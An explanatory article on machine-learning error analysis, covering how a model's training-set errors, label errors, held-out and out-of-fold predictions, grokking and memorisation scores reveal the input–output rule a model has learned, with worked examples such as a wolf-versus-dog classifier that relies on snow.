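# What a model's errors on its training data reveal about what it has learned

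## What is a training-set error, and what does it mean to ask what a model has learned?

Supervised machine learning builds a computer program from examples. Someone collects inputs, such as photographs, and gives each one a label, which is the answer the program should give. These labelled examples are the training set. An algorithm then adjusts a mathematical model until the model's outputs come close to the labels. The finished model's output often still differs from the given label on some training examples, and each of these is a training-set error.

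These errors matter because nobody writes down the rule that a trained model follows. Developers choose the examples and the training procedure, and the procedure produces the rule as thousands or billions of numbers that mean little to a person reading them. The examples where the rule and the labels disagree are one of the few places where an outsider can observe the rule. How precisely they identify it is a separate, harder question.

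### Fitting a model to labelled examples

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, it might take a photograph as input and output the probability that the photograph shows a wolf. Training usually starts with more or less random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. The training algorithm computes a loss for each output, which measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this with more examples, often going through the whole training set many times.

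A common loss for questions with two possible labels is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives a wolf picture a probability of 0.9 for "wolf", the loss is about 0.11. The loss is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6, 0.92 at 0.4, and 4.6 at 0.01. The developer takes the label with the higher probability as the model's answer, so the first two outputs count as right and the last two as wrong. The error rate is the share of examples that the model gets wrong.

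Training reduces the loss directly and the number of errors only as a by-product, so errors can rise while the loss falls. Suppose a two-class model gives one wolf picture a 0.01 probability of being a wolf and another 0.55, and an update moves the first to 0.40 and the second to 0.45. The summed loss drops from 5.2 to 1.7, but the number of errors goes from one to two. The error set, meaning all the training examples that a given model gets wrong, is therefore specific to one point in training.

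Developers also keep some labelled examples out of training altogether. They need this held-out data because a model with enough parameters can fit its training examples by storing them, much as a pupil can memorise an answer key. Learning theory has an exact way to put the difference. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, starts from a child with a picture book and an adult who tells the child, for each picture, whether it shows a dog. There is a set of possible pictures, a correct classification f, and a probability distribution D from which the pictures come. The child sees a sample of pictures with their correct labels and ends up with a classification h, the hypothesis. Its error is

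error(h) = the probability, for a picture x drawn from D, that h(x) ≠ f(x).

Nobody can compute this error rate without knowing both D and f. The error rate on the training set is the same quantity measured on the pictures used to train h, so it tends to be too low. The error rate on held-out data is a fairer estimate, as long as the held-out pictures also come from D. That condition matters because what is learned from one distribution may not apply to another. In Servedio's illustration, an animal that has learned which plants to eat on the savannah may find the knowledge useless in a rain forest.

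### A thousand pictures of wolves and dogs

Suppose a training set contains 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of dogs, all correctly labelled. Most of the wolves happen to be standing in snow, and most of the dogs are not. Training produces a model that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow in the picture and "dog" otherwise.

| Pictures | Number | The model's answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 475 | wolf | 0 |
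| Wolf without snow | 25 | dog | 25 |
| Dog in snow | 25 | wolf | 25 |
| Dog without snow | 475 | dog | 0 |

That makes 50 errors in 1,000 pictures, an error rate of 5%. Held-out pictures from the same source would give about the same rate, because snow is associated with wolves there too. On a new collection in which half the wolves and half the dogs stand in snow, the same model would get 50% wrong, no better than chance, even though only D has changed.

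The example is based on an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the outputs of classifiers. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow (or a light patch at the bottom of the picture) and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. A snow rule fits all 20 training pictures, so it makes no errors on the training set. The mistakes, such as classifying a husky in snow as a wolf, were on new pictures. In the thousand-picture version, the 50 exceptions are in the training set, where a developer can find them.

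### Three meanings of "error"

The 50 misclassified pictures are errors in the first sense, wrong outputs of the model.

A wrong label is different from a training-set error, but it can hide a false output or make a correct one count as an error. Suppose an annotator has labeled a husky as a wolf. If the husky is standing in snow, the snow model outputs "wolf", which is false but doesn't count as a training-set error because it matches the label. If the husky is standing on grass, the model correctly outputs "dog", and this counts as an error.

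Such labels are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across the test sets of ten popular datasets, based on suspicious labels that an algorithm picked out and people then checked. The rate in training sets may be higher or lower, but at 3.3% the thousand wolf and dog pictures would include 33 wrong labels, compared with the model's 50 errors. The same study found that correcting or removing the bad labels did not change the ranking of models. That is reassuring for someone comparing total scores, since the same bad labels affect every model, but much less so for someone examining one model's errors individually, because any of them may be an annotator's mistake.

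In its third sense, "error" is a single number, as in Servedio's definition or in the statement that a model has a training error of 5%.

### The total and the list

An error rate treats all mistakes as interchangeable. *MLMC* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing classifiers, makes this point about false positives and false negatives: they are different errors, and they reduce accuracy in the same way. The usual first remedy is a table of true classes against predicted classes, known as a confusion matrix. For the snow model it looks like this:

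| | Model answers "wolf" | Model answers "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 475 | 25 |
| Dog | 25 | 475 |

This table shows that the model confuses the two animals equally often in each direction. But it gives only totals and doesn't record which pictures contain snow. A model that failed on 50 blurred pictures, 25 of each animal, would produce the same four numbers.

The alternative is to list each picture the model got wrong, with its label and the model's output. In the snow model's list, every wolf is on bare ground and every dog is in snow. The pattern is clearer when the list is compared with the rest of the training set, because the model misclassifies all 25 wolves without snow and none of the 475 wolves in snow.

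Subtotals do not necessarily help, even when they concern the right feature. The model gets 25 of the 500 pictures with snow (475 wolves and 25 dogs) wrong, and 25 of the 500 without snow, so its error rate is 5% in both groups. Splitting by animal also gives 5% and 5%. Only splitting by animal and snow together gives different rates, which are 100% for dogs with snow and wolves without it, and 0% for the rest. A person who has only the subtotals, without the list and the pictures, cannot try another split and so depends on somebody else having thought of that combination.

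The same thing happens in real systems, though less neatly. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They add that testing it again only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy without any change to the system, which is the same point about D as in the wolf-and-dog example.

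Most published results don't include the model's result on each example. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run generates these records, but researchers routinely throw them away after computing the score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) sets out a shared format that stores the aggregate result in one file and the result for each example in a companion file. Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) built *ModelTracker*, an interactive display that covers the usual summary statistics while keeping each example visible, so that a developer can inspect errors directly.

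Much of this argument concerns test results that outsiders want to check. Checking is easier for a developer working with a training set, because they have both the model and the examples and can recreate the list of errors by running the model again. Anyone with the list can count the total, but the total alone doesn't show which examples the model got wrong.

### The learned rule and the internal mechanism

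Asking what a model has learned can mean two things. The first is asking what the model outputs for each possible input. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, which founded the theory Servedio describes, counts a concept as learned once the learner has acquired a program for recognising it without being explicitly programmed. People who can recognise a table have learned to do so even though, as Valiant observes, they find it hard to say what algorithm they are using. Servedio likewise notes that being able to predict labels accurately already defines a hypothesis, whether or not anyone has written it down.

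The learned rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained model implements, on all inputs and not only those in the training data. For the snow model, the rule is "wolf if there is snow, otherwise dog", which also applies to photographs that nobody has taken yet. The training set gives the rule's output on only 1,000 pictures, and other rules may give the same output on all of them.

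The second question is about the model's internal mechanism, the computation that produces its outputs. Different mechanisms can implement the same rule. For example, a snow detector might count white pixels and answer "wolf" above some threshold. One version could add up the pixels row by row and another column by column. Both would always reach the same total, so no picture could distinguish them by their answers.

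Cognitive scientists have had names for this distinction for decades. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, use Zenon Pylyshyn's term "weak equivalence" for two systems that compute the same input–output function, whether or not they compute it in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example, comparing a small network whose four units feed signals back to one another with a chain in which signals only run forward. At a chosen delay after the input, the two have identical input–output behaviour, including noise, so they can't be told apart by setting the input and reading the output, however many trials are run. Recording from a single unit inside the network distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

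People often say "the same behaviour" when they mean the same outputs on the inputs that someone has tried. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one with robust features and the other with brittle shortcuts. But if the shortcut breaks on some input where the robust feature holds, the outputs differ there, and the two models have different learned rules as well as different mechanisms. A suitable picture could in principle expose that difference through an error, whereas no picture could distinguish the two pixel counters.

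Researchers use the word "concept" for both rules and internal representations, which blurs the distinction between them. For Servedio, a concept is a function that assigns each input a yes or a no, so it is a rule. For Barez and colleagues, it is "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which a network may represent internally and which need not match any category that people have a word for. They also complain that the field uses the term inconsistently. In the first sense, the snow model has learned the concept "picture with snow in it" and attached the label "wolf" to it. In the second sense, the model might also contain a good representation of wolves' ears that has no effect on its answers.

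Errors are outputs, so they are most directly evidence about the rule a model has learned. Burnell and colleagues say that detailed breakdowns can help researchers explore the concepts a system has learned. They cite a test of spatial reasoning in which systems did much worse on problems about a "boundary" than on problems about "top" or "bottom", and they take this to suggest that the abstract concept of a boundary is harder for such systems to learn. That is reasonable as a statement about the rule, because the systems' answers are wrong more often when a boundary is involved. But the error counts don't show whether the systems lack any internal representation of a boundary or have one and fail to use it, which is a question about mechanism.

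## Why start with the training set, and how is it done by hand?

A model may misclassify a new picture because the training set contained nothing like it. Novelty can't explain an error on a training picture, because the training algorithm computed a loss on that picture, often many times, and each time shifted the parameters towards the given label. The cause must be something else, such as a bad label or the influence of the other examples. In the wolf-and-dog example, relying less on snow would help with the 25 dogs in snow but raise the loss on the 475 wolves in snow. Rarity can still be the cause, because one white husky among 1,000 pictures adds very little to the total loss.

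A correct answer on a training example is weaker evidence of what a model has learned than an error is, because the model may simply have stored the label. Linguists have made the same argument about small children. *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (Corder, 1967) repeats the observation that systematic errors are the best evidence that a child has rules, since a child who speaks correctly may only be repeating something. A two-year-old who says "This mummy chair" probably didn't copy it from an adult. Corder adds that slips of the tongue reveal nothing about what the learner knows, and that they are hard to tell from systematic errors. Models make something like slips too. If a model gives almost equal probability to "wolf" and "dog" for a picture, it may get the picture wrong only because of the random parameters that training started from. A developer can train the model again from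 a different start and concentrate on the errors that recur.

The second advantage of the training set is that looking at it doesn't spoil the held-out data. A developer who studies held-out errors and changes the model to fix them is in effect training on those examples by hand, so the error rate on them becomes lower than it would be on new data. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for engineering teams, therefore advises splitting the held-out data. A team with 5,000 held-out examples and a 20% error rate would pick 500 at random to look at, which should include about 100 errors, and would never look at the other 4,500. If results improve much faster on the 500 than on the 4,500, the team has fitted its model to the examples it studied. Training examples don't need this precaution because the error rate on them was never a fair estimate. A developer can read as many of them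 as time allows and still have all the held-out data for testing any hypothesis that results.

### Bias, avoidable bias and variance

Ng's own reason for looking at training-set errors is more practical. A model has to do well on the examples it trained on before anyone can expect it to do well on others. To find out whether it does, Ng divides the held-out error rate into parts:

- Bias is the error rate on the training set.
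- Variance is the held-out error rate minus the training error rate.
- Avoidable bias is the training error rate minus the optimal error rate, which is the lowest rate that any system could achieve on the task.

Ng points out that statisticians define bias and variance differently and that these versions are meant for deciding what to work on. His examples, for a cat recogniser and a speech recogniser, are as follows:

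| Task | Optimal error | Training error | Held-out error | Avoidable bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | about 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| Cats | about 0% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 1% |
| Cats | about 0% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Speech | 14% | 15% | 30% | 1% | 15% |

The last two rows have the same training and held-out error, but in the speech example 14% of the clips are so noisy or unclear that even a person can't make out the words. Such clips may account for almost all of the speech model's training-set errors, whereas the cat model could have got nearly all of its misclassified training pictures right.

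The optimal error rate is usually unknown, so Ng estimates it from human performance. In one of his examples, untrained people misread 15% of a set of X-rays, junior doctors 10%, experienced doctors 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. The right figure is 2%, because the optimal rate can't be higher than a rate somebody achieves. For a model with 10% training error, the avoidable bias would be zero measured against the junior doctors, but at least 8 percentage points measured against the team.

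Ng uses this arithmetic to choose a remedy. More training data usually reduces variance but has little effect on bias, while a larger model reduces bias. *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Ng's lecture slides, gives the example of a spam filter with an unacceptable 20% error rate on test emails. Its developers could try at least eight things, and comparing the two error rates rules out several of them with almost no work. Ng recommends reading the training-set errors when avoidable bias is high, meaning that the model does badly on examples it has already seen.

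### Possible causes and how to tell them apart

A training-set error can have several causes, and only some of them reveal much about the rule the model has learned. The table gives a check for each cause.

| Cause | What a check would find |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | A person who labels the example without seeing the given label or the model's output disagrees with the given label |
| Input that nobody could classify | People fail or disagree, even with the original photograph or recording |
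| Missing information | A person succeeds with the original but fails with the version that the model receives |
| Software defect | The model can't fit even two or three examples |
| Too little capacity or training | A larger model, or the same one after more training, gets the example right, and does better on similar held-out examples too |
| A competing feature that usually works | The answer becomes correct when someone changes that feature and nothing else |

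The first two causes are easy to confuse because in both cases a person who looks at the example doesn't arrive at the given label. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual check of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions checked. About a third of the questions checked had a wrong answer marked as correct, and about one in seven were unclear. MMLU is a test, not a training set, but the same two faults occur in training data. They need different treatment because a developer can correct a wrong label, but an unclear question has no correct label.

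Label errors also make up a larger share of the error set as a model improves. In Ng's example, wrong labels account for 0.6 percentage points of a 10% error rate, or 6% of the errors. If a better model lowers the error rate to 2% and the wrong labels remain, they make up 30% of the errors. Ng is describing held-out data. In a training set the trend can reverse, because a model with enough capacity also fits the wrong labels, so those examples drop out of the error set. This is one reason to check some labels on examples the model gets right, which Ng also recommends. Software can help by ranking labels by how likely they are to be wrong.

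A developer who looks at the original files can easily overlook information missing from the model's input. *Practical methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, describes a system that read house numbers from Google's Street View photographs. One component found the number and cropped the picture, and another read the digits. On some pictures, the second component gave the correct answer a very low probability. When the developers sorted the pictures to find the most confident mistakes, they saw that the first component was cropping too tightly and cutting off digits. The numbers were easy to read in the full photographs. Wider crops made the whole system much better. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a blog post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, recommends displaying the data exactly as it enters the network. Ng's spam filter is a milder case of missing information.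 It receives only the presence or absence of 100 chosen words, so two emails that contain the same chosen words give it identical input, even if one is spam and the other is a letter from a friend.

Both the textbook chapter and Karpathy's post suggest testing for software defects by training on a handful of examples, or even a single one. Almost any working model can fit that few. If the model can't, its errors on the full training set are evidence about the code, and the developer should stop trying to interpret them as evidence of what the model has learned.

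Lack of capacity is hard to establish as the cause of an error. A larger model may get the example right because it can represent the feature that matters, or because it has room to memorise the label, even a wrong one. The check in the table therefore includes similar held-out examples, which the model can't have memorised. This ambiguity is also a reason to have a person look at the label and the input first.

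That leaves errors where the label is right, the input contains enough information, a person finds the task easy, and the model has the capacity for it. For example, a model might label a dog in snow "wolf". If the answer changes to "dog" when the developer replaces the snow with grass in an image editor, the snow caused the error. These errors are the most useful for finding out what a model has learned, because the wrong answer comes from a feature that gives the right answer on most other examples.

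### Reading a hundred errors

Ng's procedure for the training set is much the same as the one for held-out data. The developer begins by drawing about 100 errors at random. Ng's rule of thumb is that 20 errors give a rough sense of the main problems, 50 a good sense and 100 a very good one. Looking at 100 pictures for a minute each takes less than two hours. The rule is roughly consistent with sampling theory. If half of all errors involve background noise, a random sample of 100 will usually put the share between 40% and 60%, while a sample of 20 could easily put it at 30% or 70%.

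In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed ten papers on language models that included errors sorted by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors and often covered less than 5% of the total, which Wu and colleagues consider too few to be representative. The size of a random sample matters more than its share of the total, so 100 errors drawn from 20,000 are about as informative as 100 drawn from 2,000. A bigger problem is that small samples can miss rare categories. If a category makes up 2% of the errors, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. The sample also has to be random for the percentage in each category to reflect the errors as a whole. The Street View developers sorted mistakes by confidence and read the worst ones, which is a good way to find defects, but those mistakes aren't typical of the rest.

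Next, the developer opens a spreadsheet with a row for each error and a column for each suspected problem, plus one for comments. An example can have ticks in several columns. New columns usually suggest themselves along the way. In Ng's cat example, someone might notice after a dozen pictures that many have an Instagram filter, add a column for it, and go back over the earlier rows. When all the rows are complete, the developer counts the ticks in each column. Ng illustrates the result for training-set errors with four clips from a speech recogniser:

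| Clip | Noisy background | Fast speech | Distant speaker | Listener's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✔ | | | In a car |
| 2 | ✔ | | ✔ | In a restaurant |
| 3 | | ✔ | ✔ | Perhaps shouting from the other side of a room |
| 4 | ✔ | | | In a café |
| Share of clips | 75% | 25% | 50% | |

The percentages add up to 150% because clips 2 and 3 each have two ticks. Allowing only one tick per clip would hide this overlap, and the person filling in the table would have to decide whether the restaurant noise or the distance caused the error on clip 2, which nobody can tell by listening. Even with multiple ticks, choosing categories takes some judgement, and people given the same description of a category don't always put the same examples in it.

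Ng's last step is to check whether a person can transcribe the clips from the same audio that the model received. If nobody can make out the words through the noise, it may be unreasonable to expect any algorithm to recognise them. But Ng also mentions speech systems that are better than people at noisy audio, so a failed human attempt is good but not conclusive evidence that the information is missing. This step is of little use for tasks that people can't do well at all, such as predicting share prices. The rest of the procedure is also less useful for these tasks, because nobody can see what the model should have noticed.

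### Comparing errors with correct examples

Ng says a developer might realise from a table like this one that the model has particular trouble with noisy clips. But the table contains only clips the model got wrong. If three quarters of them are noisy, that could be because noise causes errors or because three quarters of all clips are noisy.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 clips and the model gets 1,500 of them wrong, an error rate of 15%. Of those errors, 1,125 (75%) have loud background noise. What this means depends on how many of the 8,500 correct clips are noisy as well:

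| Noisy share of correct clips | Error rate on noisy clips | Error rate on quiet clips | Enrichment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 2.65 |
| 75% | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 13% | 31% | 0.85 |

Ng's column of ticks would come to 75% in all three rows. In the first row, the model is about eight times as likely to get a noisy clip wrong as a quiet one. In the second, noise makes no difference. In the third, the model does better on noisy clips than on quiet ones, so the errors on quiet clips are the ones to explain.

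Enrichment, in the last column, is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. In the first row, noisy clips make up 0.15 × 75% + 0.85 × 20% = 28.25% of the training set, so their enrichment is 75 / 28.25 = 2.65. Multiplying this by the overall error rate of 15% gives the 40% error rate on noisy clips. A developer can estimate these figures without listening to all 10,000 clips by drawing 100 clips the model got right at random, mixing them with the 100 errors and filling in the same columns for all 200. Ideally the listener doesn't know which clips the model got wrong, since someone looking for the cause of a failure is more likely to notice noise.

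A random sample of correct examples isn't always enough, however. The snow model has the same error rate with and without snow, so the enrichment of snow is exactly 1, even though the model responds only to snow. The comparison works only if the developer matches pictures by label, comparing wolves the model got wrong with wolves it got right. Within each label, snow completely separates the errors from the correct answers. Matching by label is a sensible default because a feature that the model treats as a sign of one label causes errors on that label when it's missing and on other labels when it's present.

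Wu and colleagues give a real example of how errors alone can mislead. They studied BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a Wikipedia passage by picking out words from it. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it picked John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. A natural hypothesis is that other names of the right type distract the model, and four of the ten experts in the study independently proposed a version of it. The errors seem to support it, since in 192 of them (5.7%) the model chose a wrong answer of the same type as the right one.

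But the model gave the exact answer 80% of the time when the answer was a name, date or other such entity, and 79% of the time when the passage also contained others of the same type. Both figures are well above its overall 68%. Passages with possible distractors are therefore not where the model does unusually badly. (Wu and colleagues also cite an accuracy of 88% when the model had picked an answer of the right type, but this is less informative, because it leaves out many of the wrong answers by definition.)

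They then replaced the wrongly chosen words in the 192 cases with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of them and to a different wrong answer in 29%. In the remaining 23%, it chose the same place in the text again, even though the symbol was now there. So a distractor was responsible for about half of these errors, even though passages with distractors are not especially difficult for the model. A developer could not have learned either fact by looking only at the errors.

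### Does a method for improving accuracy explain anything?

Ng designed this procedure to help teams decide what to work on. If 5% of a cat recogniser's errors are pictures of dogs, fixing all of them would reduce a 10% error rate to 9.5% at best, so a month spent on dogs is probably a waste. If 50% are dogs, the same month could bring the error rate down to 5%. Ng says the most helpful categories are those the developer has an idea for improving. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned has no reason to prefer fixable or large categories, since five dogs in snow that the model labels as wolves may reveal more than 50 blurred pictures.

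Error analysis can still help explain a model. In his slides, Ng recommends running diagnostics even on a model that works well, to make sure its developers understand what is going on. Karpathy writes in his post that a neural network is "effectively a compressed/compiled version of your dataset", so someone who knows the data can often see where a wrong prediction comes from.

In *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rondeau and Hazen (2018) used errors from the start to explain what makes questions hard for models. They tested six versions of three question-answering models, including BiDAF, on 10,570 held-out questions. All six answered 56% of the questions exactly right, and none was even partly right on 4%. Rondeau and Hazen read a sample, mainly of the hardest questions, guessed what made them hard, and wrote a program to measure the suspected property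 on every question, including those the models got right. They then calculated how well the property separated the easy questions from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and normally required a score of at least 0.6.

The difficulty of the text did not explain which questions were hard, scoring only 0.53. The number of question words near the correct answer scored 0.60 overall and 0.70 for separating the easiest questions from the hardest. When the answer was a name, date or similar entity, 72% of questions were easy, compared with 44% of the others. Rondeau and Hazen concluded that the models find words of a suitable type for the question and choose the ones with the most question words around them. Someone reading the errors would easily miss this learned rule, because people tend to explain a model's mistakes by the skills they would need themselves. The rule is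 only a partial account, since all the properties together scored 0.71.

Most of the manual procedure therefore still applies: the random sample, the overlapping categories and the human attempt at each item. Comparing errors with correct examples is optional for a team looking for something to fix, but essential for one trying to explain the model. Ng's remedies don't carry over. The snow model has a training error of 5%, about the same held-out error, and an optimal error rate near zero. By Ng's accounting, it has 5% avoidable bias and hardly any variance, so the standard advice is to try a larger model. A larger model might memorise the 50 exceptions and go on using snow for every other picture. Its training error would then fall to zero while its held-out error stayed at 5%, and the pictures that could have exposed the snow rule would no longer be among its training errors. A developer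 who wants to understand the model should read the errors before enlarging it.

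## What is left to examine when the model makes no training errors?

Enlarging the snow model could eliminate its training errors without changing its answers on new pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020) write in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that neural networks trained with standard algorithms typically reach 95–100% accuracy on the training set, even when their accuracy on new data is much lower. A developer who wants to examine the training errors may therefore find few or none.

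### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a perfect training score means by removing the relationship between the training inputs and their labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels such as "cat" and "truck", and replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training pictures with a random one. They then trained several ordinary networks on the randomly labelled pictures, with the same settings as for the true labels.

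| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.48% |

All four networks make no training errors, yet one is right on most new pictures and two do no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Even when trained on true labels, the two designs differ by 33 percentage points in accuracy on new pictures.

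Training took longer on the random labels, but only by a small factor. The networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 labels, a network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, and their Inception network had 1.65 million.

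Networks trained with only some of the labels scrambled still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network can evidently learn a regularity from the correct labels while memorizing the random ones.

Zero training errors would be much better evidence that a model generalises if the model were simpler. A model that could implement only 100 rules would almost never fit 1,000 random labels by luck, so a perfect score would suggest that its rule also works on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this argument does not apply to deep networks because they fit random labels nearly perfectly, which means that the set of rules they can implement is not simple, and yet they generalise well on natural data.

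### Grokking

Unlike random labels, the data in grokking follow a general rule, but the network learns it long after its last training error. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this delay on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. In some cases, performance on new examples rose from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted its training set.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such networks. The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37 because the count starts again after 113. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on only some of them. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100% while accuracy on the others stayed low. Much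 later, the network could do those too.

The trained network represents each number as an angle. It adds a and b by turning through one angle and then the other, and a full turn leads back to the start, as on a clock. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(ω(a + b − c)) at several frequencies ω, and this value is greatest when c is correct.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training sums. It then gradually forms the rotation mechanism while retaining the stored answers. In the final phase, called cleanup, training removes those answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), performance on new sums jumps during cleanup because noise from the memorised answers badly hampers the general method until then.

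The network made no training errors when it had only memorized a table of sums, and it still made none once it could add. Its internal mechanism also changed well before the rule it had learned did, so during the middle phase, a developer would have missed the new mechanism even when testing the network on new sums.

It is unclear how often grokking happens in ordinary training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, so it is not limited to arithmetic, but they had to induce it. They also eliminated it on algorithmic data. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks.

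### What an empty error set establishes

An empty error set shows that the model has enough capacity and training to fit the labels, and it makes a serious software defect less likely. It also excludes some rules, such as the plain snow rule, which gets 50 of the thousand pictures wrong. But "snow, except in these 50 pictures" fits every label, and so does a rule based on the animals' faces, even though the two would label a new picture of a husky in snow differently.

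A lack of training errors also does not show that the labels are right. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image networks on versions of CIFAR-10 in which between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the networks disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels, even when more than half were wrong.

We can recover some of this lost information by looking at errors the model made earlier in training, or by asking what it would have output for an example if that example had not been in the training set.

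### Leaving an example out of a linear regression

Suppose a linear regression predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single number, the price per kilometre, chosen to minimise the sum of squared errors. The training set has nine trips of 1 km, each recorded at £2, and one trip of 9 km recorded at £28. The best-fitting price is £3 per kilometre.

| Trip | Recorded fare | Prediction, trained on all ten trips | Error | Prediction, trained without this trip | Error |
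|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1 km trip | £2 | £3 | −£1 | £3.01 | −£1.01 |
| The 9 km trip | £28 | £27 | +£1 | £18 | +£10 |

All ten training errors are the same size, so they don't reveal that one trip is unlike the others. A model fitted to only the other nine trips predicts a fare of £18 for the long trip, which is £10 less than the recorded fare.

Statisticians call the error on a training example its residual. The two kinds of error are related by

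training residual = (1 − h) × left-out residual,

where h is the example's leverage, the amount by which its own prediction moves when its recorded value moves by 1. If the long trip had cost £29, the fitted price would have been £3.10 and the prediction £27.90, which is £0.90 higher. Its leverage is therefore 0.9, and a left-out error of 10 shows up as 1. Each short trip has a leverage of only 1/90, so its training error is almost the same as its left-out error.

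We can derive the formula by first changing the record for the long trip to £18, the value predicted from the other nine trips. The best fit to all ten trips is then the same as the best fit to those nine, because that fit already minimizes the error on the nine and has no error on the tenth. Raising the record back to £28 moves the prediction by h times the £10 difference, or £9, and leaves a residual of £1.

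In a linear regression, the leverages normally add up to the number of parameters. The taxi model has one parameter, and its leverages, one of 0.9 and nine of 1/90, add up to 1. No leverage can exceed 1, so in a model with as many parameters as examples, every leverage is exactly 1 and every training residual is zero, whatever the recorded values are. The formula then reduces to zero equals zero times the left-out residual, so finding the left-out error requires fitting the model again. Much the same is true of large networks that fit every label.

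### Out-of-fold predictions

Retraining a network for each of 50,000 examples would take far too much computation. The usual compromise is to divide the training set at random into a few equal parts, or folds, and for each fold, train a copy of the model on all the others. Each copy then makes predictions for the fold it did not train on. With four folds, four training runs give every example an out-of-fold prediction, meaning a prediction by a copy trained without that example.

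With the thousand wolf and dog pictures, each copy would train on 750, and snow would still give the right answer for about 95% of them. The copy has no stored label for a left-out wolf on bare ground, so it would probably answer "dog". Across the four folds, the copies would make roughly the same 50 errors that the larger model avoided by memorizing labels. A developer can then examine these as ordinary training-set errors and compare them with correctly classified pictures of the same animal.

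This method can fail when the training set contains duplicates. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that about 35% of the test documents in a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Similar pairs within a training set would often fall into different folds, so a copy of the model trained without one document would still have trained on its duplicate or near-duplicate. The developer should keep known duplicates in the same fold.

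Out-of-fold errors are also made by the copies, which train on less data than the finished model and may learn somewhat different rules. An out-of-fold error on a white husky shows that training on the other pictures with this procedure leads to the answer "wolf". The finished model answers "dog", either because it memorized that picture or because it learned something from it about white huskies in general.

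### The memorisation score

Because training involves chance, a single left-out prediction can be a fluke. Feldman and Zhang therefore use probabilities. Their memorisation score for an example with input x and label y is

mem = Pr[h(x) = y, trained with the example] − Pr[h(x) = y, trained without it],

where h is now the trained model, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. If models get a white husky right 98% of the time when it was in their training set and 5% of the time when it wasn't, its score is 0.93. A typical wolf in snow is right either way and scores about 0. When a model fits its whole training set, the first probability is close to 1, so the score is roughly the error rate on the example when it is left out.

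Estimating this directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that each run helped to estimate every example's score. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 labels. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 models trained on any given picture, and the other 1,200 or so did not.

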